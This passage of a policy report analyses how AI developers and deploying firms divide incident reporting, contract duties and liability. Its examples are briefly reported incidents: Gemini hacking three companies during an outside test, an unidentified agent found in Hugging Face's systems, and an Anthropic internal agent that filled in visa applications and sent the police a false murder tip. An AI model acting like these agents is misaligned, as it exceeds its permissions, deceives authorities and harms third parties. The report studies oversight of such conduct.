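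The original developer is still the provider of the original model. If the software company or the police contact the developer, it may have to report to the AI Office, because the original model may have indirectly contributed to the death. But the developer can't see the conversations and may not be able to test the fine-tuned version, so it would struggle to tell whether the model's original abilities or the new training helped the attacker. New York's concession to developers in this position makes the report easier to write but doesn't involve the firm that has the missing facts.

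If the company doesn't report the attack, the developer may never learn of it. Even a developer that carefully monitored its own API would find no trace of it.

### How developers find out, and who else can report

Under the Code, developers should look for incidents as well as wait for reports. Hennis describes a measure that suggests monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use a model. Signatories also commit to checking police and media reports, and to making incident reporting easier for users and for firms that build on or modify their models.

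These methods suit an event that is already public and that someone has linked to a particular model. They would be less useful in the hospital case, because malware doesn't normally show which model helped write it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent to its source. This could have helped Hugging Face, which caught an agent in its systems and didn't know whose it was. Tracing would help much less when a person copies code out of a chat window and runs it later.

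Developers can also learn of incidents from companies that test their models. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. SB 53 does not require a lab like this to report incidents unless it has trained a frontier model.

One option for a deploying firm that wants to report voluntarily is California's Office of Emergency Services, which must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The software company or a hospital could report there, but the office asks the public to report the same kind of incident as developers, and the hospital attack probably isn't one.

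Gao describes an EU tool that lets any person or company complain to the AI Office about suspected violations within the office's exclusive authority. The coding assistant would fall outside that authority. The separate channel for downstream providers is also for complaints, not incidents. Neither is a good fit for a company that wants to report that someone used its product to attack a hospital.

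People who work with AI providers can also report suspected violations confidentially through the EU's whistleblower tool. SB 53 protects only certain employees of frontier developers, so an engineer at the software company who went to the authorities without permission couldn't rely on it.

Some AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also share information with each other under a voluntary agreement (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of how the companies use the agreement unclear. They made it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, so the software company wouldn't be a party to it.

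The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate activities. The distinction matters because a warning to other developers might stop the next attack within hours, while a report to a regulator may contribute to a fine or a new rule months later. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. If lawmakers write those requirements only for developers, much of the information will still be shared only if deploying firms pass it on.

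### Whether deploying firms should have to report

The best argument for a duty on deploying firms is that the developer's duty is often ineffective without one. In the hospital case, the developer could report only at hour 74, and only because the software company chose to call. The company also knew which customer's password the criminal had stolen, which could have helped the police stop a second attack. A duty limited to serious harm would be a very small burden for most firms, because most would never have anything to report.

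GovAI's recommendations would only partly close this gap. They would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, require independent investigations of the most serious cases, and specify what data developers must preserve. These changes would have helped considerably in the Hugging Face case, but they would help less in the hospital case, where the most useful data belongs to a different company. A rule about preserving data would also need to cover deploying firms and hosts.

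A reasonable objection to making both the developer and every company that uses its model report an incident is that regulators would get duplicate reports. If attackers used a new trick to get past a popular model's safeguards through 200 companies' products, regulators would get 201 reports about one weakness. In the EU, these could be spread across 27 countries. Small firms might also send vague or mistaken reports to protect themselves, and the AI Office would have to sort through them while an attack was still going on.

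The 200 duplicate reports would still show how far the attack had spread, which the developer might not know, especially if some of the products ran on other companies' clouds. A shared reference number would let regulators group them. Requiring deploying firms to tell the developer, and the developer to send one combined report, would avoid most of the duplication.

A more serious risk is that firms would avoid learning about incidents. If the duty to report begins only when a firm knows about an incident, the firm can reduce its chance of having to report by deleting logs early, ignoring alerts or choosing not to investigate. Developers already have this incentive, and a company worried about its reputation may have it even without a reporting law. But a new duty would strengthen it for thousands of firms, many of which have no security staff to object.

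Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the reporting duty when a firm should reasonably have known of an incident, and by requiring the firm to keep records for a short time. Such a requirement would conflict with privacy promises like Apple's and with the needs of banks and hospitals, although some customers might accept records stored in an account they control.

Firms also need a reason to report incidents. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection would have to be limited, or a careless firm could escape the consequences of its own failures by reporting them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine examples from safety-critical industries, considers the separate roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. That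 distinction would be useful here because a deploying firm could have a duty to report serious harm and a protected, voluntary way to report near misses.

On balance, a narrow reporting duty seems worthwhile. A deploying firm should have to tell the developer within a day or two if it has good reason to think its product helped cause a death or a serious cyberattack. The EU has chosen a similar design for high-risk systems, whose users must report incidents to the provider first. A firm that runs a downloaded model should also report directly to an authority, because the developer has no logs to check the firm's account against.

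## How contracts divide safety duties

A developer and a customer that deploys its model already have a contract, so they could agree on prompt notice of serious incidents without waiting for a new law. But most customers accept the developer's standard terms online. Those terms give the developer wide powers to forbid uses and cut off customers, but they require little of the product testing and reporting that only the customer can do.

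### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy is the developer's contractual list of forbidden uses. Both Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* has a similar list. Anthropic and OpenAI differ on government work. OpenAI allows law enforcement and national security uses that it has reviewed and approved. Anthropic bans using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, though it may write different limits into a government contract.

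Both developers also set conditions on some lawful uses, and Anthropic has extended its own. Its August 2025 rules applied only to consumer-facing products, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. It covers anyone who uses Claude to recommend decisions about, for example, a person's job, credit or medical treatment. A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI helped produce it.

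A bank that ranks job applicants with a Claude-based assistant already needs a qualified reviewer, a year before the EU's high-risk rules apply to hiring software. Only Anthropic can enforce this requirement, and the bank could avoid it by switching to another developer's model.

The bans can also hinder safety testing. Developers' frameworks mostly leave tests of the finished product to the deploying firm, and a serious test includes attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic forbids such attempts without its prior authorization. OpenAI forbids circumventing its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", although it allows model evaluation and benchmarking. A careful deploying firm should therefore ask permission before testing its own product this way, but neither developer's policy sets a deadline for a reply.

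In November OpenAI also clarified its ban on using its models to help train substitutes for them. The ban covers using the models to write training tasks or score another model's answers, as well as copying their outputs. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. This is a fair safety argument, though the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors.

### How the rules reach other firms' customers

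A flow-down clause requires a customer to impose the same duties on its own customers. The standard terms are mostly weaker than this. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a software company may build Claude into its products only if its users also follow the usage policy. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 required the customer not to let end users break OpenAI's policies and held the customer responsible for end users' activities.

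Anthropic also says its usage policy applies directly to people who use products built on Claude. But an engineer at a bank has probably never seen the policy, and a contract doesn't normally bind someone who hasn't agreed to it. In practice, Anthropic can act against the software company or block the traffic. The software company can hold the bank to the policy only if its contract with the bank includes suitable terms.

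OpenAI uses a true flow-down clause for one feature. Its *Service terms* (2026) require a firm that offers OpenAI's synthetic voices to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to make end users follow the same rules. OpenAI could use similar wording for cyber or biology safeguards, but its general API terms don't include it.

Both developers are stricter with firms that pass on access to the model itself. Anthropic allows resale only with its express approval. Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that lets third parties access its models directly. This rule covers gateways, but not ordinary products that use a model, such as coding assistants.

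A customer that buys Claude through a cloud host has duties to two companies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require the customer to follow the host's policies too, and disclaim responsibility for the host's platform. Anthropic (2024) already required customers on Google's cloud to answer its questions about compliance. For its most capable models, Anthropic now also reserves the right to retain and review cloud customers' data, despite any earlier promise of zero retention. Amazon has stopped sharing this data, so Anthropic currently sees less on Bedrock than its contract allows.

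### The main clauses compared

OpenAI sells to US agencies under a separate version of its agreement, which the government's central purchasing agency approved in April 2026. This version removes several powers that OpenAI has over ordinary customers.

| Clause | Anthropic, standard terms | OpenAI, standard terms (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice | Not compared here | Material changes need both signatures |
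| Notice the customer must give | Its account is compromised or under attack | Unauthorized access to its account or the services | The same, plus spikes in severe abuse for some API customers |
| Checks on the other firm | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its use | Customer can request OpenAI's security audit report | Same as standard |
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected policy violation, security risk, legal ban, a supplier's withdrawal or a material rise in costs | Policy violation, legal requirement or emergency | Legal requirement or emergency |
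| If an outsider sues the developer | Customer pays if the claim concerns a policy violation or the customer's data | Customer pays if the claim concerns a violation, its product or its content | Customer doesn't have to pay OpenAI's costs, but promises that its product won't cause claims |
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees |

OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* dates the new agreement to January 1, 2026 and indicates that it has the same limit on damages and similar grounds for suspension.

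Small differences in the notice clauses could determine whether the developer hears about an attack. Anthropic requires notice if the account the software company uses to reach Claude has been compromised, but the criminal who logs in to the coding assistant with a customer's stolen password has not touched that account. OpenAI requires notice of unauthorized access to "the Account or the Services", which arguably includes a stolen login to a product built on its model, so the software company would probably have to report the login.

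OpenAI's most demanding public safeguards are in an addendum for agencies that use its FedRAMP service, a version approved under the US government's security program for cloud products. An agency that builds a product with the API must:

- limit a chatbot to particular topics or ground it in trusted documents;
- authenticate outside users whose text goes to the model;
- run a moderation tool and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse;
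- monitor for misuse if outsiders can generate code, and have a person review code before it goes live.

Commercial customers could follow most of these rules without much difficulty. A software company that sells a coding assistant to banks has its own reasons to authenticate users and watch for abuse, and the fourth rule is aimed at this kind of product.

### Who pays for harm

The standard terms put much of the financial risk on the deploying firm. Suppose the software company pays Anthropic $20,000 a month, and an employee of one of its customers uses the assistant to attack a hospital. The hospital sues Anthropic and wins $30 million. The employee broke the usage policy, so the software company must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this duty.

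If the hospital sues the software company instead, Anthropic doesn't have to cover the loss, because it promises to defend customers only against intellectual property claims. The software company could argue that poor safeguards were to blame, but Anthropic provides no warranty that the service works correctly, and the software company could normally recover no more than $240,000 in damages. For beta services, the limit is $1,000 at most.

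The software company doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. The list omits ordinary negligence, so it's unclear how much protection the company would get if Anthropic had merely tested the model carelessly.

Such a clause gives the software company a good reason to prevent misuse. But a small company can't pay $30 million, and Anthropic still owes the hospital if that company goes bankrupt. Developers therefore have a financial reason to care about their customers' safeguards even when the contract assigns the cost to someone else.

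OpenAI gives API customers one financial reason to keep safeguards on. It normally defends them against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. It could attach a similar condition to other benefits, such as higher usage limits.

### Duties the standard terms leave out

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms don't require a deploying firm to follow the developer's safety framework, test the finished product for dangerous capabilities, or keep records for an investigation. The firm must follow the usage policy, but it can comply fully and still sell a product without testing its safeguards.

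The gap is widest after fine-tuning. Anthropic's fine-tuning clause treats the training data as the customer's content and exempts fine-tuning from the general ban on training. It doesn't require the customer to test the new model or report what it can do. If a drug company found that its tuned model had become unexpectedly good at designing toxic chemicals, it would have to avoid using the model for weapons, but it wouldn't have to tell Anthropic. Anthropic asks users to report harmful outputs but doesn't require them to.

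OpenAI's trusted-access terms for biology set a stricter rule, requiring customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. But the rule covers only misuse, so a customer could know about a newly discovered ability for months without having to report it.

The contracts also leave out the developer's own safety commitments. Anthropic's commercial terms define the parties' entire understanding as the terms themselves and a list of included documents, which omits the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer that chose Claude because of that policy would have trouble suing for breach of contract if Anthropic ignored it. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match its documentation, including published documentation. A customer could argue that a published safety report counts as documentation, but a court might well decide that the word means technical instructions.

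### Licenses for downloaded weights

Some licenses for downloadable models impose almost no restrictions, while others contain terms like those in a usage policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. A firm may change the model and sell the result if it keeps the required notices and marks its changes. The license doesn't forbid dangerous uses or require incident reports.

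Meta's 2025 Llama 4 Community License is more restrictive. A firm that distributes the model or a product containing it must pass on a copy of the license, which includes an acceptable use policy. Meta can end the license of a firm that breaks the rules, and the firm must then delete the model. But Meta can't easily detect a violation or delete the firm's copy of the model. These terms probably work best against large companies with lawyers and a reputation, because such companies are easier to find than an anonymous user.

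### Negotiated deals

The contracts for the largest deployments are not public. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and would include models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In the announcement, the companies didn't say who decides what is appropriate or what happens if they disagree.

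Apple and Google disclosed even less about safety. Their joint statement doesn't specify which company tests the finished versions, whether Apple must warn Google about a serious failure, or whether Google can require Apple to withdraw a model. The contract may cover all of this well, but Apple's hundreds of millions of users have no way to check.

Companies can reasonably keep prices and security arrangements secret because they are sensitive, but the division of safety duties usually isn't. Companies could publish a one-page summary of who tests, who monitors and who reports without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

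### Written agreements under the EU's AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act makes some of these terms compulsory. A company that provides a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks emergency patients, needs a written agreement with each supplier of the system's tools, services or components, including the model's developer. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act.

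Suppliers that release their tools publicly under a free and open-source license are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. A developer that publishes such a model's weights could therefore need agreements with companies it has never heard of. The article doesn't specify how this would work. A standard document published with the weights might be enough, although the developer could hardly promise individual help in it.

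The article also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which must be free and easy to use. Small companies could then ask for an official text instead of arguing over each clause, but a large developer could refuse to use it. The EU has postponed the article's duties, along with others, and they will cover the coding assistant only if it becomes high-risk.

Data protection law gives an idea of what stronger rules could achieve. EU law already requires a detailed contract when one company processes personal data for another, so OpenAI has a standard addendum. In it, OpenAI promises to report a data breach to the customer within 72 hours, help with the customer's legal assessments and, in some cases, allow an audit. It also promises to impose comparable duties on its own suppliers and remain liable for them. OpenAI makes these promises to both small and large customers.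 Its terms contain no comparable promises about dangerous capabilities.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The developer's most powerful contractual right is to suspend access to the model, and a deploying firm can lose access without doing anything wrong. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers lost both models for 19 days, until July 1.

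Anthropic may suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. That exclusion is understandable when a government order takes effect immediately, but it also applies when Anthropic suspends a service because one of its suppliers has withdrawn or because its own costs have risen materially.

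The software company might have promised its bank customers that the coding assistant would work 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, far less than 19 days. If the assistant ran only on Fable 5, the company would owe the banks whatever compensation it had promised and couldn't recover any of it from Anthropic.

Switching to another model is sensible, but rushing the switch creates its own risks. The replacement may refuse different requests, respond differently to the same instructions and need different filters. A company that hasn't tested it in advance must either leave customers without a product or give them one with untested safeguards, and commercial pressure strongly favors the second option.

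The order covered only foreign nationals, so a deploying firm such as a bank might have been able to show which of its users were still allowed access. A contract could specify in advance what evidence the firm must keep, though the government would still have to accept it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is an example of a customer having more power than the developer. The military got some of its access to Claude through other firms. In November 2024 Palantir, a defense software company, announced with Anthropic and Amazon that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude within Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic relied heavily on contract terms to limit how officials used the model, because there were several firms between it and them.

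Government buyers had also accepted those limits elsewhere. Anthropic's terms for federal customers, which a reseller posted in 2025, still required compliance with its usage policy. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

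The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the designation to February 27 and identifies its legal basis as 10 U.S.C. 3252. This law lets the Pentagon tell a contractor to exclude a particular supplier from its subcontracts for national security systems. A defense company can therefore lose the right to use a model in its product because the government and the model's developer disagree, even if the product has met every requirement.

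Two courts reached different results on parallel supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

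The government has a serious argument that a military planning an operation around a model needs to know the supplier won't withdraw or alter it halfway through. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the usage policy, and similar powers in a military contract would be an operational weakness. The government can also argue on democratic grounds that elected officials, courts and Congress are supposed to decide which military uses are lawful, and that a company's executives don't answer to voters.

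But much of this argument applies to any developer that maintains its own model. The Pentagon could also have sought narrower terms, like those in the government's approved agreement with OpenAI, or bought another model. That agreement limits suspension to legal requirements and emergencies and sends disputes through the normal process for federal contracts, during which OpenAI must keep performing. A supply-chain designation goes further because it can also affect what contractors buy.

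OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and described three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic wanted. The difference may lie in the exact wording or in who decides whether a use breaks the rule, but an outsider would need the full contract to tell. OpenAI also criticized competitors for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That criticism is reasonable, because a usage policy can't prevent misuse without some way to detect violations and act on them.

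OpenAI has since argued that the democratic process should settle many of these questions, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Legislation would also be better for deploying firms, because a company such as Palantir can't satisfy both a developer that forbids a use and a government customer that insists on it. A law would give all three the same rule.

### Clauses that would close the gaps

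Developers and deploying firms could fix much of this with a few additional clauses. In plain words, they might read:

1. The developer tells the deploying firm which capability thresholds the model has reached and which safeguards its safety decision depends on. It reports any important change within five days.
2. Before launch, the deploying firm tests the finished product for the dangers the developer has identified. It may try to bypass the safeguards for this purpose.
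3. If the firm has good reason to think that fine-tuning has increased a dangerous ability or weakened the model's refusals, it tells the developer within two days. It doesn't release the new version until both have agreed on safeguards.
4. If the firm has good reason to think its product helped cause a death or a serious cyberattack, it tells the developer within two days and preserves the relevant records.
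5. The firm imposes the duties to test and report on any customer that builds another product with the model.
6. The developer limits a suspension to the users or functions involved when it safely can. It names a fallback model in advance and refunds unused prepaid fees.

The duty to report after fine-tuning needs a matching duty to test, or a firm could avoid reporting by not testing. The duty to test should apply only to models that reach a high capability threshold or to products with many users. If the deploying firm hosts the weights on its own servers, the developer would also need a right to inspect the test results.

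These clauses would be hardest to obtain where they matter most. A small software company can't make Anthropic promise better information or gentler suspension terms, and it must accept changes to the standard terms on 30 days' notice or leave. A very large customer can refuse to test or report, and the developer may not want to lose its business. This would be less of a problem if every major developer adopted the same standard clauses, because a customer couldn't avoid them by switching models.

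Confidentiality makes weak terms hard to notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred both parties from making public statements about the agreement or their relationship without written permission. It also required disputes to go to arbitration, which is usually private. If a deploying firm discovered that a developer had withheld important test results, the public and the model's other customers might never learn of the dispute.

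The people most exposed to harm usually can't enforce the contract. OpenAI's government agreement, for example, expressly gives third parties no rights. A hospital harmed by an attack could still sue for negligence where the law allows, but it couldn't use that contract to require a product test beforehand. If the developer and a valuable customer decided to ignore a testing clause, no one else could enforce it. Lawmakers could change this by making a few safety clauses compulsory, as they did for personal data, and letting a regulator enforce them.

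## Which firm should carry the duty

If lawmakers make some safety duties compulsory, they must decide which firm should carry them. One reason to bind only the deploying firm is that it is closest to the users, but a developer may do less safety work itself if it knows that its customers must make their products safe.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this possibility with game theory, which works out what each firm would choose if it could predict the other's response. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. The game has a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for one market:

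1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product or both.
2. The developer builds a model with performance p0 and safety s0.
3. The specialist can raise these to p1 and s1 but can't lower them.
4. The firms share the revenue, which rises with p1 and s1. The developer gets a fraction d and the specialist gets the rest.

If either firm decides that the product isn't worth making, both get nothing.

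In the simplest version, each unit of final performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. The payoffs are:

developer's profit = d(p1 + s1) − p0² − s0²

specialist's profit = (1 − d)(p1 + s1) − (p1 − p0)² − (s1 − s0)²

The full version gives each cost and each kind of revenue its own weight and adds a term for how safety work affects the cost of performance.

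The solution starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, and leave performance aside for now. One more unit of safety earns the specialist 1/2 and has a marginal cost of 2(s1 − s0). These are equal when s1 − s0 is 1/4, so without a rule the specialist adds 1/4 to whatever level of safety it receives. The developer can predict this, and the same calculation for its own share leads it to choose s0 = 1/4. Final safety is therefore 1/2, and each firm's profit is 1/2 × 1/2 − (1/4)² = 3/16, or about 0.188.

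The same formulas give the results under different rules:

| Minimum safety | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the finished product | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

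### Why a weak rule can backfire

A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the finished product makes it slightly less safe than the 0.50 the firms would have reached with no rule, because the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. With no rule, a developer that did no safety work would earn only 0.125, because the specialist would stop at 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because doing all the work costs 0.240 and brings in revenue of 0.245. The developer therefore does no safety work and earns more.

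In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 cuts final safety by almost a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by doing its share. Laufer offers a comparison in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

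The problem can remain even if the firms renegotiate the revenue split in response to the rule. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game with different rules and revenue splits, and modeled the bargaining in three standard ways. Some weak rules backfired under all three.

### Why both firms can gain from a stronger rule

With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the finished product, final safety is twice what it would be with no rule, and both firms earn more. They don't agree to this themselves because the developer can't rely on the specialist's promise to reach 1. Once the developer has paid to raise its model to 0.5, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The developer expects this and never makes the larger investment. A rule that binds both firms makes the specialist's promise believable.

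However, a strong minimum for the finished product alone produces the same level of safety. The developer then does just enough work to keep the specialist from quitting, and the specialist makes no profit. A real company in that position would probably leave the market after its first unexpected cost. In this example, the best argument for regulating both firms is therefore that it keeps specialists in business. If the minimum were above 2, no division of the work would let both firms break even, and nobody would make the product.

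These results don't depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires and some pair of higher minimums benefits both firms whenever costs follow this squared pattern and safety and performance don't affect each other's costs too strongly. They also find that a minimum for the developer alone never backfires.

### What the model leaves out

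The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they didn't, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so a minimum couldn't make the product less safe. A bank may pay more for a coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but it probably won't pay more for one that is better at refusing to help with biological weapons. A minimum therefore seems more likely to backfire for ordinary reliability than for catastrophic risks. It could still backfire for catastrophic risks, because developers already spend money on those safeguards, partly for their reputation, and could spend less.

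The profit formulas also leave out harm to anyone other than the two firms. If an attacker uses the assistant against a hospital, the hospital's losses don't appear in either firm's profit, so a rule that makes both firms richer isn't necessarily the best rule for the public.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can only add safety. In practice, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, a case they leave for later research. Their formal results cover only one developer and one specialist. A real developer has thousands of customers, and might keep up its safety work because some would otherwise switch to a competitor.

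Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law and can't show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. It can still help check a law's design. Most current laws on frontier models put the main duties on the developer and require little of ordinary products. In the model, that design raises safety but leaves the specialist to do only what is profitable. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent is closer to the risky design, because the duty falls on the firm that offers the system. Regulators could check whether image-model developers weaken their own safeguards as app makers add filters.

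### Three ways to regulate firms that modify models

Lawmakers have more choices than a minimum safety level. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* compares three policies for the risk that a firm makes someone else's model more dangerous:

- **Duties on the firm that modifies the model.** It might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the new version and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous change. But it would have to supervise a large and varied group of firms, and many of them know too little about the original model to recognize a problem.
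- **Duties on the original developer to limit the risk from modifications.** It might have to test likely changes, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and leave a margin of safety. This involves fewer firms with more expertise. But the developer can't foresee every change, most of these measures don't work for downloaded weights, and the regulator may be unable to act against the firm that caused the problem.
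- **No new regulation, but voluntary guidance or clearer liability law.** Guidance is quick to issue, and liability can cover dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about. But firms can ignore guidance, and a court case normally comes after the harm.

The paper recommends that governments issue guidance now, and that any law for original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. It also recommends that governments monitor the harm that modified models cause and be ready to regulate some of the firms responsible.

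The paper proposes a narrow test for choosing those firms. It applies only if the original model is already regulated. A firm would then have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the developer, a large gain in a dangerous ability, or heavy use of compute. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

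The paper suggests that "heavy use" could initially mean 10% of the compute that brings an original model under regulation. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, as it is for systemic risk in the EU, the threshold for modifiers would be 10^24 FLOP, which is lower than the one the EU's one-third test sets for any model above 10^25. Even that is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses, so most modifiers that came under regulation would do so through the rule about safeguards. That rule covers a firm that deliberately removes a model's refusals, but not one that damages them by accident and never notices.

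### Comparisons with drugs and aircraft

Other industries have rules for products that one firm makes and another changes. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, strength and form. In the EU and the UK, the maker of an approved drug can make minor changes if it notifies the regulator, but needs approval for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness.

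Aircraft rules are similar. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving wingtips to an existing airliner needs a supplemental type certificate. The regulator examines whether the new part is sound and how it affects the whole aircraft. For a very extensive change, the company may have to certify the aircraft as a new design.

The aircraft comparison is more helpful for AI. A chemist can check whether two pills have the same ingredient, but two models with equal scores on a safety test may behave differently on other questions. The aircraft rules account for the risk that a safe part can make a safe machine dangerous, and the same risk is a reason to test a finished AI product as well as its model. Copying these rules directly would be impractical, though, because aircraft designs change slowly, while a software company may change its instructions to a model several times a week. The regulator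 could reasonably require approval for a few major changes and records for the rest.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also describes a less burdensome idea from the food industry. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and which business they sold it to, so that regulators can trace contamination in both directions. Similar records for AI models would help after an incident if nobody knew which model a product had used.

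These proposals address only firms that modify a model. The paper defines modification broadly enough to include prompts and scaffolding, so the proposals would cover some products that use an API. But it excludes firms that use a model as it is, and it leaves hosts such as Amazon Bedrock for later research. A firm that sells an unmodified frontier model to customers it hasn't checked could therefore contribute to serious harm and still be outside the proposals.

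### How liability divides responsibility

Liability law reaches further because it can apply to any firm whose product causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

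Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks emergency patients and uses another firm's model. The program ranks a patient too low, and the patient dies. Under the directive:

- The software company is liable if its program was defective, even if the defect came from the model.
- The developer is also liable if the model was a defective component and made the program defective. A model that the program reaches through an API would probably count as a component.
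- The developer has a defense if the defect came from the design of the program, or from the software company's instructions to the developer.
- If both firms are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the firm that pays can seek a contribution from the other.

The indemnities in developers' contracts can change how the two firms share the cost, but neither firm can use a contract to avoid paying the family.

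This division suits AI products because the family doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that injured people often know too little about a model to prove their case. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

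Responsibility for a modified product depends partly on whether the original manufacturer controlled the change. Authorizing a change counts as controlling it, so a developer that offers a fine-tuning service may remain liable for the versions customers create with that service. A drug company that downloaded a model's weights and trained them on its own servers would be more clearly responsible for the result.

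The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that lost money in a cyberattack couldn't use it. The family of a patient who died because of the attack could bring a claim, and the firms couldn't reduce their liability by pointing to the criminal's role. But the family would have to show that the AI product was defective, which is difficult if it had only answered a series of harmless-looking questions.

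### The US debate on strict liability

American lawmakers are discussing similar ideas. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes the background. In October, Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered frontier AI companies to immediately disclose all known incidents of this kind and help affected organizations.

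Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares the company to the owner of a tiger, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger injures. Under ordinary negligence law, by contrast, the developer and the deploying firm can each argue that they took reasonable care and that the other should have prevented the harm.

Strict liability removes much of that argument, but lawmakers still have to decide which firm it applies to. The proposals in Congress differ:

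- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).
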